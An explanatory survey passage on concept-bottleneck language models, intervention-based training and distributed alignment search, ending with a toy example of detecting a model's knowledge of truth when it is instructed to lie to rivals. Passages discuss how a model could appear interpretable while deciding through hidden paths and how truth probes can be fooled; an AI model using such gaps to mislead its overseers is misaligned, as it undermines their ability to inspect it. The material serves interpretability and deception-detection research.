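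No list of concepts covers everything needed to generate text. Concept bottleneck generative models, introduced in 2024, therefore add a second channel without labels, and a loss that pushes this channel to represent something different from the labelled concepts.

### CB-LLM

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the design to language models. They called it CB-LLM and made one version for classification and another for generation.

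For classification, they asked ChatGPT to suggest concepts for each class and used a sentence embedding model to score how similar each text was to each concept. They then trained a layer of neurons to reproduce the scores. On Yelp reviews, switching off the "overpriced" neuron changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about prices. In the other 564, either the neuron was responding to something else or the second model failed to detect the complaint.

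Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero on every text outside the class for which ChatGPT had suggested the concept. This raised accuracy on the film-review dataset SST2 from 90.1% to 94.1%, close to the 94.6% of an ordinary fine-tuned model, but it also put the correct answer into the concept labels. If ChatGPT suggested "amazing flavors" for positive reviews, that concept gets a score of zero in every negative review, even one that praises the food.

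The generation version starts from Llama-3-8B. Its final activation feeds two parallel layers, one with a neuron for each labelled concept and one with unlabelled neurons. A linear layer turns both sets of values into scores for the next token.

With this design, the model can put everything it needs into the unlabelled layer and ignore the concept neurons. Sun and colleagues therefore add an adversarial module. A linear classifier tries to predict the concept from the unlabelled layer, while that layer learns to make the classifier's predictions uniform. The full loss is

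L = L_concept + L_token + L_classifier + L_uniform + λR

where L_classifier trains the classifier, L_uniform trains the unlabelled layer to defeat it, and R keeps the weights from concept neurons to tokens small and sparse. The classifier is no longer needed once training ends.

To steer the model, they set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens, and used another classifier to check whether the text matched the concept.

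| Dataset | Concepts | Detection accuracy | Steering success | Steering success without the adversarial module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 96.4% | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 2 | 98.6% | 95% | 69% |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 94.4% | 85% | 52% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia categories) | 14 | 99.2% | 76% | 21% |

Without the adversarial module, detection accuracy changed by less than half a point, but steering became much worse. The same happened with AlignSAE when Yang and colleagues removed the term that keeps concept information out of the unlabelled coefficients. In both cases, a concept could be detected from its labelled slot while the model used a copy stored elsewhere.

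The steering made the text somewhat less fluent. Generated Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 13.0 under the original Llama-3-8B, compared with 6.6 for reviews from an ordinary fine-tuned model. The task was easy by current standards, since the concepts were the datasets' own classes and each text belonged to exactly one.

### Labels for 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs, extends the design from a handful of concepts to 33,732. Madsen and colleagues trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens, followed by another 150 billion in a phase called mid-training. Labelling so much text by hand is impossible, so they built a pipeline called Atlas:

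1. Split 6.6 million sample documents into 44 million chunks of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. A 24-billion-parameter language model writes 10 to 15 tags for each chunk. For a passage about fishing in a Pokémon cartoon, these include "anime", "fishing-techniques" and the tone "lighthearted".
2. Group the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discard incoherent clusters, let the language model name the rest, and merge near-duplicates.
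3. Train an annotator, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict the concepts in a chunk.
4. Run the annotator on all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

About 33,600 of the concepts describe content, such as areas of mathematics or medicine. The rest cover tone, references to demographic groups, and a few categories related to alignment.

The language model that wrote the tags also rated how strongly each label was present in its chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50. The annotator's predictions on new chunks, the kind of label Steerling learned from, averaged only 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count ratings of 2 or higher as successes, although 2 means a weak or tangential connection.

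Nine annotators also judged whether 100 concepts were recognisable from only the words that were unusually frequent in chunks with each concept's label. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, called 27% borderline and judged 17% incoherent. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted these word lists, without knowing who or what had written each name.

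| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The names therefore describe the word lists at least as well as names written by people. The study doesn't test whether the annotator attaches the concepts to the right chunks, or whether Steerling's directions match the names.

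### Known, unknown and leftover parts

Steerling fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It generates 64-token blocks from left to right, but can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. The concept layer also works with ordinary next-token models, and Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models of both kinds.

The layer sits between the last transformer layer and the output scores. It splits the final activation h into three parts:

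known part = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

unknown part = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …

leftover term = h − known part − unknown part

Each named concept i has a learned direction Kᵢ and a value kᵢ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from h. The 101,196 unknown concepts work the same way but have no labels. The model then adds the three parts and takes the dot product of the sum with each token's output vector.

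Suppose h = (3, 1) and the output vector for "court" is (2, 1), so "court" scores 7. Let the law concept have the direction (1, 0) and one unknown concept have the direction (0, 1), each with the value 0.5.

| Part | Vector | Contribution to the score of "court" |
|---|---|---|
| Known | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| Unknown | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Leftover | (2.5, 0.5) | 5.5 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 7 |

The contributions add up exactly to the score, but they would for any choice of directions and values. If we renamed the law direction "cooking", or picked a random direction, the leftover term would make up any difference. We could split the score this way in any finished transformer.

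With 134,928 directions in 4,096 dimensions, or about 33 per dimension, the directions have to overlap. Madsen and colleagues argue that the design avoids superposition because each concept has its own learned vector. Learning the vectors this way means there is no need to search for them after training, but they still interfere with each other.

To save parameters, the unknown part's directions are all combinations of 256 shared vectors, so they span at most 256 dimensions. Anything in the activation outside that space must go into the known part or the leftover term.

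### Four losses and teacher forcing

The training objective in the main run gives equal weight to four losses:

L = L_text + L_concept + L_reconstruction + L_independence

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the masked tokens. L_reconstruction trains the unknown part to match what remains of h after subtracting the directions of the labelled concepts, which should shrink the leftover term. L_independence penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts. The last two losses update only the network that computes the unknown part.

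L_concept has to deal with labels that apply to a whole chunk and don't mark which tokens express the concept. If kₜ is the concept's value at token t, the layer treats the values as independent probabilities and computes the chance that the concept appears at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

For three masked tokens with values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this gives

P = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64

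If the chunk has the label, the loss is −log 0.64 = 0.45. If it doesn't, the loss is −log 0.36 = 1.02. For a chunk with the label, the gradient on each token's value before the sigmoid is proportional to its value after the sigmoid, so the third token's gradient is five times as large as the first's. Fraser used a similar pooled loss to let a model select which token to anchor.

The formula is sensitive to small values repeated over many tokens. If a concept has a value of 0.01 at each of 75 masked tokens, P is 53%. The loss also treats every missing label as evidence that the concept is absent, although the annotator may have missed it.

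The predicted concept values are unreliable early in training, so Madsen and colleagues used teacher forcing, which replaces the predicted known part with one built from the true labels. They began by doing this at every step, reduced the probability to 50% during pretraining, and phased it out during mid-training. A similar schedule replaced the predicted unknown part with its reconstruction target. Teacher forcing also limits leakage, for the same reason that training on true labels did in the original concept bottleneck model.

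In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probability of teacher forcing strongly affected how well the directions matched their named concepts. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens promoted by each direction fit the concept's name. The average rating rose to about 3.7 when the probability stayed at 50% but stalled near 2.6 when it fell to zero. The model predicted text equally well in both cases.

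This makes sense if teacher forcing works like the supplied flags in Phi-3-Mini. The model receives correct information about the whole chunk, so L_text rewards directions that promote words typical of each labelled concept. Lowering the same probability for the unknown part made little difference.

### The path around the named concepts

When Steerling generates text, the three parts always add up to the original activation, so the concept layer doesn't change the output. If the model raises a concept's value, the leftover term falls by the same amount, and the token scores stay the same. The architecture alone therefore doesn't make the model use its concepts.

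Madsen and colleagues restrict the leftover term during training by applying dropout, which randomly removes some of it, so the model predicts better if the concepts carry the information needed for the prediction. The dropout rate was 10% during pretraining and 30% during mid-training, so most of the leftover term still gets through.

Removing the leftover term would create a real bottleneck, but in a test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing it made the loss higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion on which guessing gives 25%, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, and the leftover term was kept.

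An earlier version of the design had no such term. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes removing the direct path from activation to output, and reports learning curves that almost overlap with those of ordinary models. This is hard to reconcile with the later test. The results may differ because the later test compressed the unknown directions, which the earlier description does not mention. In a separate test, compression reduced the concepts' share of the output from about 90% to 80%, which suggests that the unknown part could no longer reproduce as much of the activation.

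### What the concept layer costs

To estimate the cost to performance, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token and diffusion models (the kind that fills in masks), with and without the concept layer. The models had between about 10 million and 5 billion parameters. They then fitted the validation loss with the formula

loss = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. From the smaller models, the formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the measured loss was 2.72. A simpler extrapolation, a straight line on logarithmic axes, predicted 2.25.

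The forecast is impressive given how far it extrapolates. Training Steerling took 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, about 250 times the most used for any of the smaller concept models. Training compute for those smaller models varied only 31-fold, much less than the "three orders of magnitude" stated in the summary of the results.

An accurate forecast does not show that the concept layer does little harm to performance, however. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed with scale. But in their fits, models with the layer improve faster with compute than ordinary models do, which would eventually make the layer an advantage. They attribute this to the smallest models, in which the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters and uses them poorly. At 8 billion parameters, its share is about 4%. The most direct evidence of the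 layer's effect on performance would come from an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way without it.

They instead compare Steerling with open models of similar size, mostly from 2023 and 2024, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The averages below cover seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
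|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base model does fairly well for its compute, but the gap to the stronger models grows to about 20 points after instruction training. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the concept layer. Some of the model's weaknesses had other causes, including too little code and mathematics in its training data and a masking schedule that eventually hid most of the text.

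### What the interpretability scores measure

The four measures of the concept layer itself include concept contribution, which is the share of a token's score that comes from the known and unknown parts, and alignment, which is a 1-to-5 rating of how well a concept's promoted tokens match its name.

| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
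| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept contribution (maximum 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment (maximum 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

A concept loss of 0.002 looks excellent, but it averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. Consider a predictor that ignores the text and gives every concept the same probability p. If the average chunk has m labels, the best choice is p = m/33,732, and the loss is

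−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

| Labels per chunk | Loss of the constant predictor |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0012 |
| 7 | 0.0020 |
| 8 | 0.0022 |
| 15 | 0.0039 |

Madsen and colleagues do not state the average number of labels in the training text. When they checked the annotator, they rated 4.93 million predictions on about 597,000 chunks, or roughly eight per chunk. If the training text is similar, a predictor that ignores the text would score about 0.0022, which also rounds to 0.002. It would do better still if it used the frequency of each concept.

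A detector that narrowed each chunk down to 16 candidate concepts, half of them correct, and gave each a probability of 50% would have a loss of 16 × log 2 ÷ 33,732, or about 0.0003. Steerling's loss of 0.002 is very weak evidence that it detects concepts well. It doesn't prove that Steerling detects them badly, because Steerling's task is harder, with partly masked text and noisy labels.

An AUROC for each concept would be more informative. Ismail and colleagues measured the AUROC on labelled segments for three sizes of the earlier model and found that it stayed flat. In the later experiments, the concept loss improved with compute, but it showed no trend until a final phase lowered the learning rate and switched the model to its own concept predictions.

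Concept contribution also needs careful reading. Its formula uses absolute values:

(|known| + |unknown|) ÷ (|known| + |unknown| + |leftover|)

where each term is that part's contribution to a token's score. The value of 0.876 therefore includes the unknown concepts, which have no labels, and there is no separate figure for the named ones. Parts that cancel also count in full. If the known part adds 10 to a score, the unknown part subtracts 10 and the leftover term adds 1, concept contribution is 20/21, or 95%, even though the final score equals the leftover term's contribution.

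Alignment is the strongest evidence that the names are meaningful. A rating of 4 means most of the promoted tokens fit the name, with minor noise, so an average of 3.77 suggests that many directions push the output towards suitable words. The rating doesn't measure whether the concept's value kᵢ rises on suitable text, because it uses only the direction Kᵢ.

The advantage over unlabelled concepts may also be modest. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names the unknown concepts after training, based on the tokens they promote. These include concepts for British spelling and for the word "you" in six languages. For coherence, computed from the model's representations, most known concepts score around 0.35 to 0.45 and most unknown ones around 0.20 to 0.30. But a language model rated both groups about equally crisp, at 7 to 8 out of 10. Labels evidently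 help determine which concepts the model represents, but many directions can be interpreted without them.

The independence loss measures only linear relationships between the known and unknown parts. During pretraining it did not cover the leftover term, so nothing directly penalized a second copy of a concept there. Madsen and colleagues added such a penalty in mid-training, and the independence loss fell, but it then rose by 85% during instruction training. They suggest that concepts in an assistant's answer may differ from those in the user's message, which would make them harder to predict.

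### Could the model only look interpretable?

Soon after the model's release, LessWrong user simulus objected in *simulus shortform* that training the model to match concept labels resembles the "Most Forbidden Technique", which means optimising a model against the same signals that people use to inspect it. The model might then produce convincing concept readings that have no causal effect on its decisions.

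The release post the critic was responding to, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, already contains a partial answer. Concepts reach the output through a linear path, so every prediction splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts. If someone changes a concept's value and holds the leftover term fixed, the scores change by exactly the predicted amount, which a probe attached to the side of a model does not guarantee.

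However, the guarantee covers only the last step of the computation, and it holds even if a direction has the wrong name. It also doesn't rule out the critic's concern that earlier layers might determine the next word and pass it through the leftover term, while the concept values match the labels but contribute little. The sum would still be exact, but the explanation would leave out the reason for the output.

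The teacher-forcing experiments are a better answer than the linear path. Alignment improved from 2.6 to 3.7, which shows that training can give the directions suitable effects on the output. As with the flags in Phi-3-Mini, a more direct test would be to set the named concepts to zero on ordinary text, in this case while holding the leftover term fixed.

### Steering Steerling-8B

The main method uses ordinary steering rather than changing a concept's value in the concept layer. It adds the concept's direction to the residual stream at every masked position, starting in an earlier layer. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* explains that the steering weakens as the model fills in the masked positions. The strength varies between concepts so that the direction's largest effect on any token's score, calculated from the output vectors, is always the same. Because later layers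 process the added vector nonlinearly, the exact sum in the concept layer is not enough to predict the full effect.

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 random concepts. A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept, and again for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
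|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it made the text worse. Even after mid-training, steering had a combined score no better than that of prompting the earlier, weaker model.

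The first round of tests also found that for about a third of the concepts, the value kᵢ stayed near zero however strongly the researchers added the direction Kᵢ. The concept layer still has a separate detector and steering vector for each concept, because the model computes kᵢ with one set of weights and writes the concept with another. Pretraining had never required the detector to respond to the steering vector.

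Subtracting a concept's direction to suppress it lowers the scores of the tokens it promotes, but also raises the scores of tokens that point the other way. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, this promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract the concept's effect only from the tokens it promotes. They also apply a negative push in the earlier layers.

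Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies concept control to harmful requests. The researchers suppressed concepts linked to harmful answers and also copied the pattern of concept values from the reply "I cannot help with that". Together, these changes reduced the share of prompts that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 corrective examples had a smaller effect.

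The result shows that the concept layer gives practical control over the output. It is weaker evidence that individual concepts match their names, because copying the whole pattern of a refusal could work no matter what the concepts mean. The test used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how often the same changes would make the model refuse harmless ones.

To improve steering, Madsen and colleagues made it part of mid-training. They prepared about 400 million tokens with labels for individual tokens, added a concept's direction at the positions that express it, and trained the model with two extra losses:

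L_respond = −log k

L_express = −log(total probability of words typical of the concept)

L_respond makes the concept's value rise when its direction is present, and L_express makes the output change to match. In a shorter run of 10 billion tokens, adding these losses raised the quality of steered text from 0.989 to 1.139 and the concept score from 1.208 to 1.244. General abilities hardly changed. Mid-training without these losses had already raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208, so most of that score's improvement did not come from them.

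L_express also makes a high alignment rating less informative. Madsen and colleagues point out that their original training never specified which tokens a concept direction should promote, so a high rating was informative. This phase trains the model on almost exactly that, at least for the concepts in the smaller dataset. But the average rating rose only from 3.73 to 3.77, so most of the alignment had developed before these losses were introduced.

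## Training on the effects of interventions

Most of the losses described so far reward a direction for matching a label, even if the model bases its predictions on a copy of the feature stored elsewhere. An alternative is to change the activation during training and reward the direction only if the output changes as expected for the named feature. This is usually done with an interchange intervention, which replaces the feature's value with its value from another input.

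### Swapping one variable between two sentences

Suppose a model continues "Today the judge" with "is" and "Yesterday the judges" with "were". A simple explanation is that it works out two variables, the subject's number and the tense, and picks the verb that fits both. Researchers call such an explanation a causal model. It lists the variables and gives a rule for computing each one.

To test whether the direction d represents number, one runs the model on both sentences and saves the activation at the same layer and position. The first sentence is the base and the second is the source. One then runs the base again with only its value along d replaced by the source's. If d has length 1, the new activation is

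h′ = h_base + (d·h_source − d·h_base)d

With h_base = (1, 4), h_source = (5, 2) and d = (1, 0), this gives (5, 4). The later layers continue from there, and the causal model supplies the answer they should reach:

| Input | Number | Tense | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "Today the judge" | singular | present | is |
| Source: "Yesterday the judges" | plural | past | were |
| Base with the source's number | plural | present | are |

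If the model still outputs "is", the swap was too weak or the model does not use d. If it outputs "were", d encodes tense as well as number. The swap therefore tests two of the three parts of tracking at once, but it can reveal extra content in d only if that content changes the output. The test is most informative when the expected word differs from the model's output for either sentence alone, as it does here.

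### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this test into a loss. They choose in advance which neurons should hold a variable, then train the network on swaps:

L_swap = sum over pairs of inputs of loss(network's output after the swap, causal model's answer after the same swap)

In the example, the loss for this pair is −log p("are"). The gradient passes back through both runs, so the earlier layers learn to write number into the chosen neurons and the later layers learn to read it from there. A second copy of this feature elsewhere doesn't help reduce the loss, because it still has the value "singular" after the swap. The model may keep the copy, but the chosen neurons have to override it.

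The share of swaps that give the expected answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues show how it can differ from ordinary accuracy with a tiny network that computes "A and B". Each of its two hidden numbers should represent one input, but also contains a little of the other:

first = 0.45A + 0.05B

second = 0.05A + 0.5B

The network answers "true" when the two numbers add up to more than 1. It is right on all four inputs but fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps. In one failure, A and B are both true in the base, and only A is true in the source. Swapping the first number should change nothing, since A is true in both, but the sum falls from 1.05 to 1.00 and the answer becomes "false".

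One training step fixed all six failures, mainly by raising the weights of 0.45 and 0.5 to about 0.50 and 0.55. The two weights of 0.05 stayed the same, so each number still contained some of the other input, but too little to change an answer. Perfect interchange accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a variable carries no other information.

The first of three larger tests used images of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer, and the test images show digits in positions where they never appeared during training. In the table, "label loss" means training the network so that a linear classifier can identify each digit from its assigned neurons.

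| Training | Test accuracy | Interchange accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Label loss | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Swaps | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Swaps and label loss | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Swapping parts of the images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps only between matching positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The label loss alone did not improve generalisation. The last row shows that swaps also helped little unless they moved a digit's representation from one position to another. Those swaps probably worked because they gave the later layers the combinations missing from the training images. That would also explain why swapping parts of the images worked nearly as well.

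In the second test, a network had to follow commands in a grid world, such as walking to a small red circle. When the commands used new combinations of size and shape, it produced the right sequence of actions 42% of the time after ordinary training, 39% with a label loss, 66% with swaps and 75% with both. All four kinds of training did badly when the route required a new direction, and the best result was 15%, from training with both.

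In the third test, BERT classified whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Swap training brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100% when the variable was placed in layer 6 or later. Training on extra recombined sentences also gave perfect answers, but very low interchange accuracy. Of the three tests, this one gives the clearest evidence that swaps can determine how a model organises its computation as well as what it answers.

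Causal proxy models, also from 2022, use the idea to explain an existing model. A proxy learns to imitate that model, and swapping a concept's neurons in the proxy should predict what the original would output if that concept in the text were different.

### Distributed alignment search

In a finished model, a variable may lie along a direction that mixes many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for such directions without changing the model's weights:

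1. Rotate the base and source activations with a learned matrix R, so that z = Rh.
2. Replace the first k numbers of the base's z with the source's.
3. Rotate the result back and let the model continue.
4. Adjust R so that the causal model's answer becomes more likely.

For k = 1, this is the swap along d from the example, with the first row of R as d. In small networks, DAS found subspaces that passed every swap for two variables: whether two things are equal, and whether one word entails another. The entailment subspace turned out to consist of smaller parts that represented the identities of the words, so the name "entails" left out much of its content even though the subspace had passed the test.

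Later versions mostly change how the method chooses the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, and replaces the manual search for k with a learned mask. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the rotation with an invertible non-linear function. Its swaps use pairs of prompts with and without a feature, so it can also handle features that do not lie along a straight line.

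### Losses for necessity, sufficiency and independence

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, combine interventions with a concept layer. Their network, CCW-Net, converts the last activation of a frozen model into one vector per concept and computes the output from these vectors alone, with no leftover term. Three losses then train the effects of the concepts:

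| Loss | Intervention | Squared penalty on |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Give an absent concept a vector typical of its presence | any change in the output |
| Sufficiency | Switch on each present concept by itself and add up the effects | the distance from the correct output |
| Independence | Switch on all concepts together | the difference from the sum of their separate effects |

Suppose the output is 0 with every concept off and should be 4. Turning on "climb" alone adds 2, turning on "lead pursuit" alone adds 1, and turning on both gives 4. The sufficiency and independence penalties are then both (4 − 3)² = 1.

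The necessity loss is an odd fit for steering with the concepts because it trains the output to stay the same when an absent concept is switched on, whereas an interchange intervention should change the output. It also works against the sufficiency loss, which trains the same concept to drive the output whenever it is present.

Rountree and colleagues tested CCW-Net on aircraft control, a driving game and bird images, but not on language. They measured how much of the concepts' total effect came from concepts labelled as present:

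| Task | CCW-Net | Same design without the causal losses | Earlier concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving game | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Bird images | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the architecture, in which an absent concept's vector shrinks towards zero and contributes almost nothing. The causal losses add 6 points on aircraft control and 2 on driving, with overlapping confidence intervals in both cases. The results also depend on clean labels. In separate runs on aircraft control, corrupting 10% of the labels lowered the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy barely changed.

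### What training on swaps requires

Someone has to write down the causal model before training, and it has to specify the correct output for every swap. This is easy for verb agreement but much harder for a feature like "about law", because no single next word is correct after a swap turns an article on tennis into one about law. One can instead train on a whole distribution of next words, as a recent version of DAS called CDAS does. CDAS takes this distribution from the model's own run on the source, so the target would be wrong if the source also differed in other ways that should not carry over.

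Passing the test also doesn't show that the causal model is the only one that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies DAS as a method in which researchers first choose an algorithm and then search for it in the network. The paper finds that many different algorithms can match the same network.

### Is a successful swap an illusion?

A more serious worry is that DAS might create the effect it is meant to find. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x through three hidden numbers:

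h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output doesn't depend on the first number, and the second is zero for every input, so only the third carries the signal. Swapping along d = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third number unchanged. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the swap changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source. The swap produces this match by taking the difference between the inputs from the first number, which has no effect on the output, and writing it into the second, which is otherwise always zero.

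They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, which can complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once, here "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first.

| Swap | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
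| Same direction without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the entire MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, but copying one direction within it nearly halved that preference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is illusory. They consider the residual stream direction faithful because its effect hardly depends on parts that later computation does not use.

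Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the test for an illusion also rejects the third hidden number in the toy network, which obviously carries the signal. Without the part of this direction that has no effect on the output, a swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8. They see such cases as ordinary facts about distributed representations, and they regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, compared with about 85% for Alpaca.

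The objection to the toy test is sound, and Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the roles of the three numbers depend on the choice of axes. Low accuracy is a weaker defence, because a direction can matter without flipping many answers by itself if several components each shift the answer partway.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a way to settle such cases without defining an illusion. It compares each learned swap with copying the entire activation at the same place, which involves no training and so shows what the network itself transmits. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

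Suppose the source differs from the base by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit increase in either number. Copying both numbers then has an effect of 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) has an effect of 1.21, because it also moves the second number, which is the same in both inputs. If the output depends only on the second number, copying both numbers has no effect, but copying along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an effect of 0.5, which is the same illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe.

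Standard DAS favours such directions because its loss keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models and found that, at the last activation before the output, its median effect was 1.6 to 3 times that of copying the entire activation (a full swap), depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, to target the full swap's effect instead of the largest possible one, the resulting effect was typically within 3% of the target. Inside six small models, standard DAS had a larger effect than the full swap at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, it changed the output even though the full swap had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small.

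By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6%. Part of its effect probably comes from the training objective, but the direction isn't an illusion, since the whole activation clearly carries the information. The comparison applies only when the expected answer is the source's own. In the example with the judges, copying everything would give "were", so it could not show how strongly swapping number alone should favour "are".

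### Can a flexible map match anything?

DAS with a rotation can only find variables that lie in a linear subspace. Nonlinear maps remove this restriction, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof needs a few assumptions, mainly that different inputs never produce the same activation and that every possible output can be produced by some activation at each layer. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself, and return an activation that produces the required answer.

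In practice, the match doesn't require a network that can do the task. In tests on the same kind of sentence about two names, interchange accuracy reached 100% on Pythia language models with random weights. With a linear map, however, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training and came close to 100% only at the end.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, for which the proof does not hold. This is reasonable if the feature is linear, but it assumes part of what the experiment might have been meant to find out. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests that the maps can learn some of the task too.

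Testing on new material is a better safeguard. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't show that training on limited data will find one that generalises. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the new names. Researchers should therefore test a method such as the one in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* on words and templates absent from its training pairs. They should also test it on a copy of the model with random weights, where a high score would show that the result comes from the map rather than from anything the model learned.

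## When the labels fit a different feature

Labels meant for one feature also fit any other feature that matches them on every training example. In the earlier example, where every legal text is a court ruling and every other text is a chat message, "about law" and "formal" have identical labels. The loss depends only on the labels and the activations, so training for either feature gives the same direction, and adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help.

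### Truth or what the instructions ask for

Suppose a model knows a secret bit and is instructed to report it truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. The instructed answer then matches the true bit with allies and is its opposite with rivals. Suppose also that the model's activation consists of two numbers. The first represents the true bit as 1 or −1, and the second represents the instructed answer more strongly, as 2 or −2.

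A researcher who looks for a truth direction using only ally trials, and takes half the difference in means, gets (1, 2). If they add rival trials labelled with the true bit, the second number averages to zero and they get (1, 0).

| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Activation | Score with (1, 2) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
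| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

Both directions rank the bits perfectly on ally trials. On rival trials, (1, 2) ranks them in reverse, for an AUROC of 0, although the activation still contains the truth. If the model had represented the truth more strongly, with (2, 1) for an ally trial with bit 1, the ally trials would have given the direction (2, 1), which also works on rival trials. The activations, not the name the researcher had in mind, therefore determine which feature an ambiguous probe follows.

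### Perfect aliasing in a deception game

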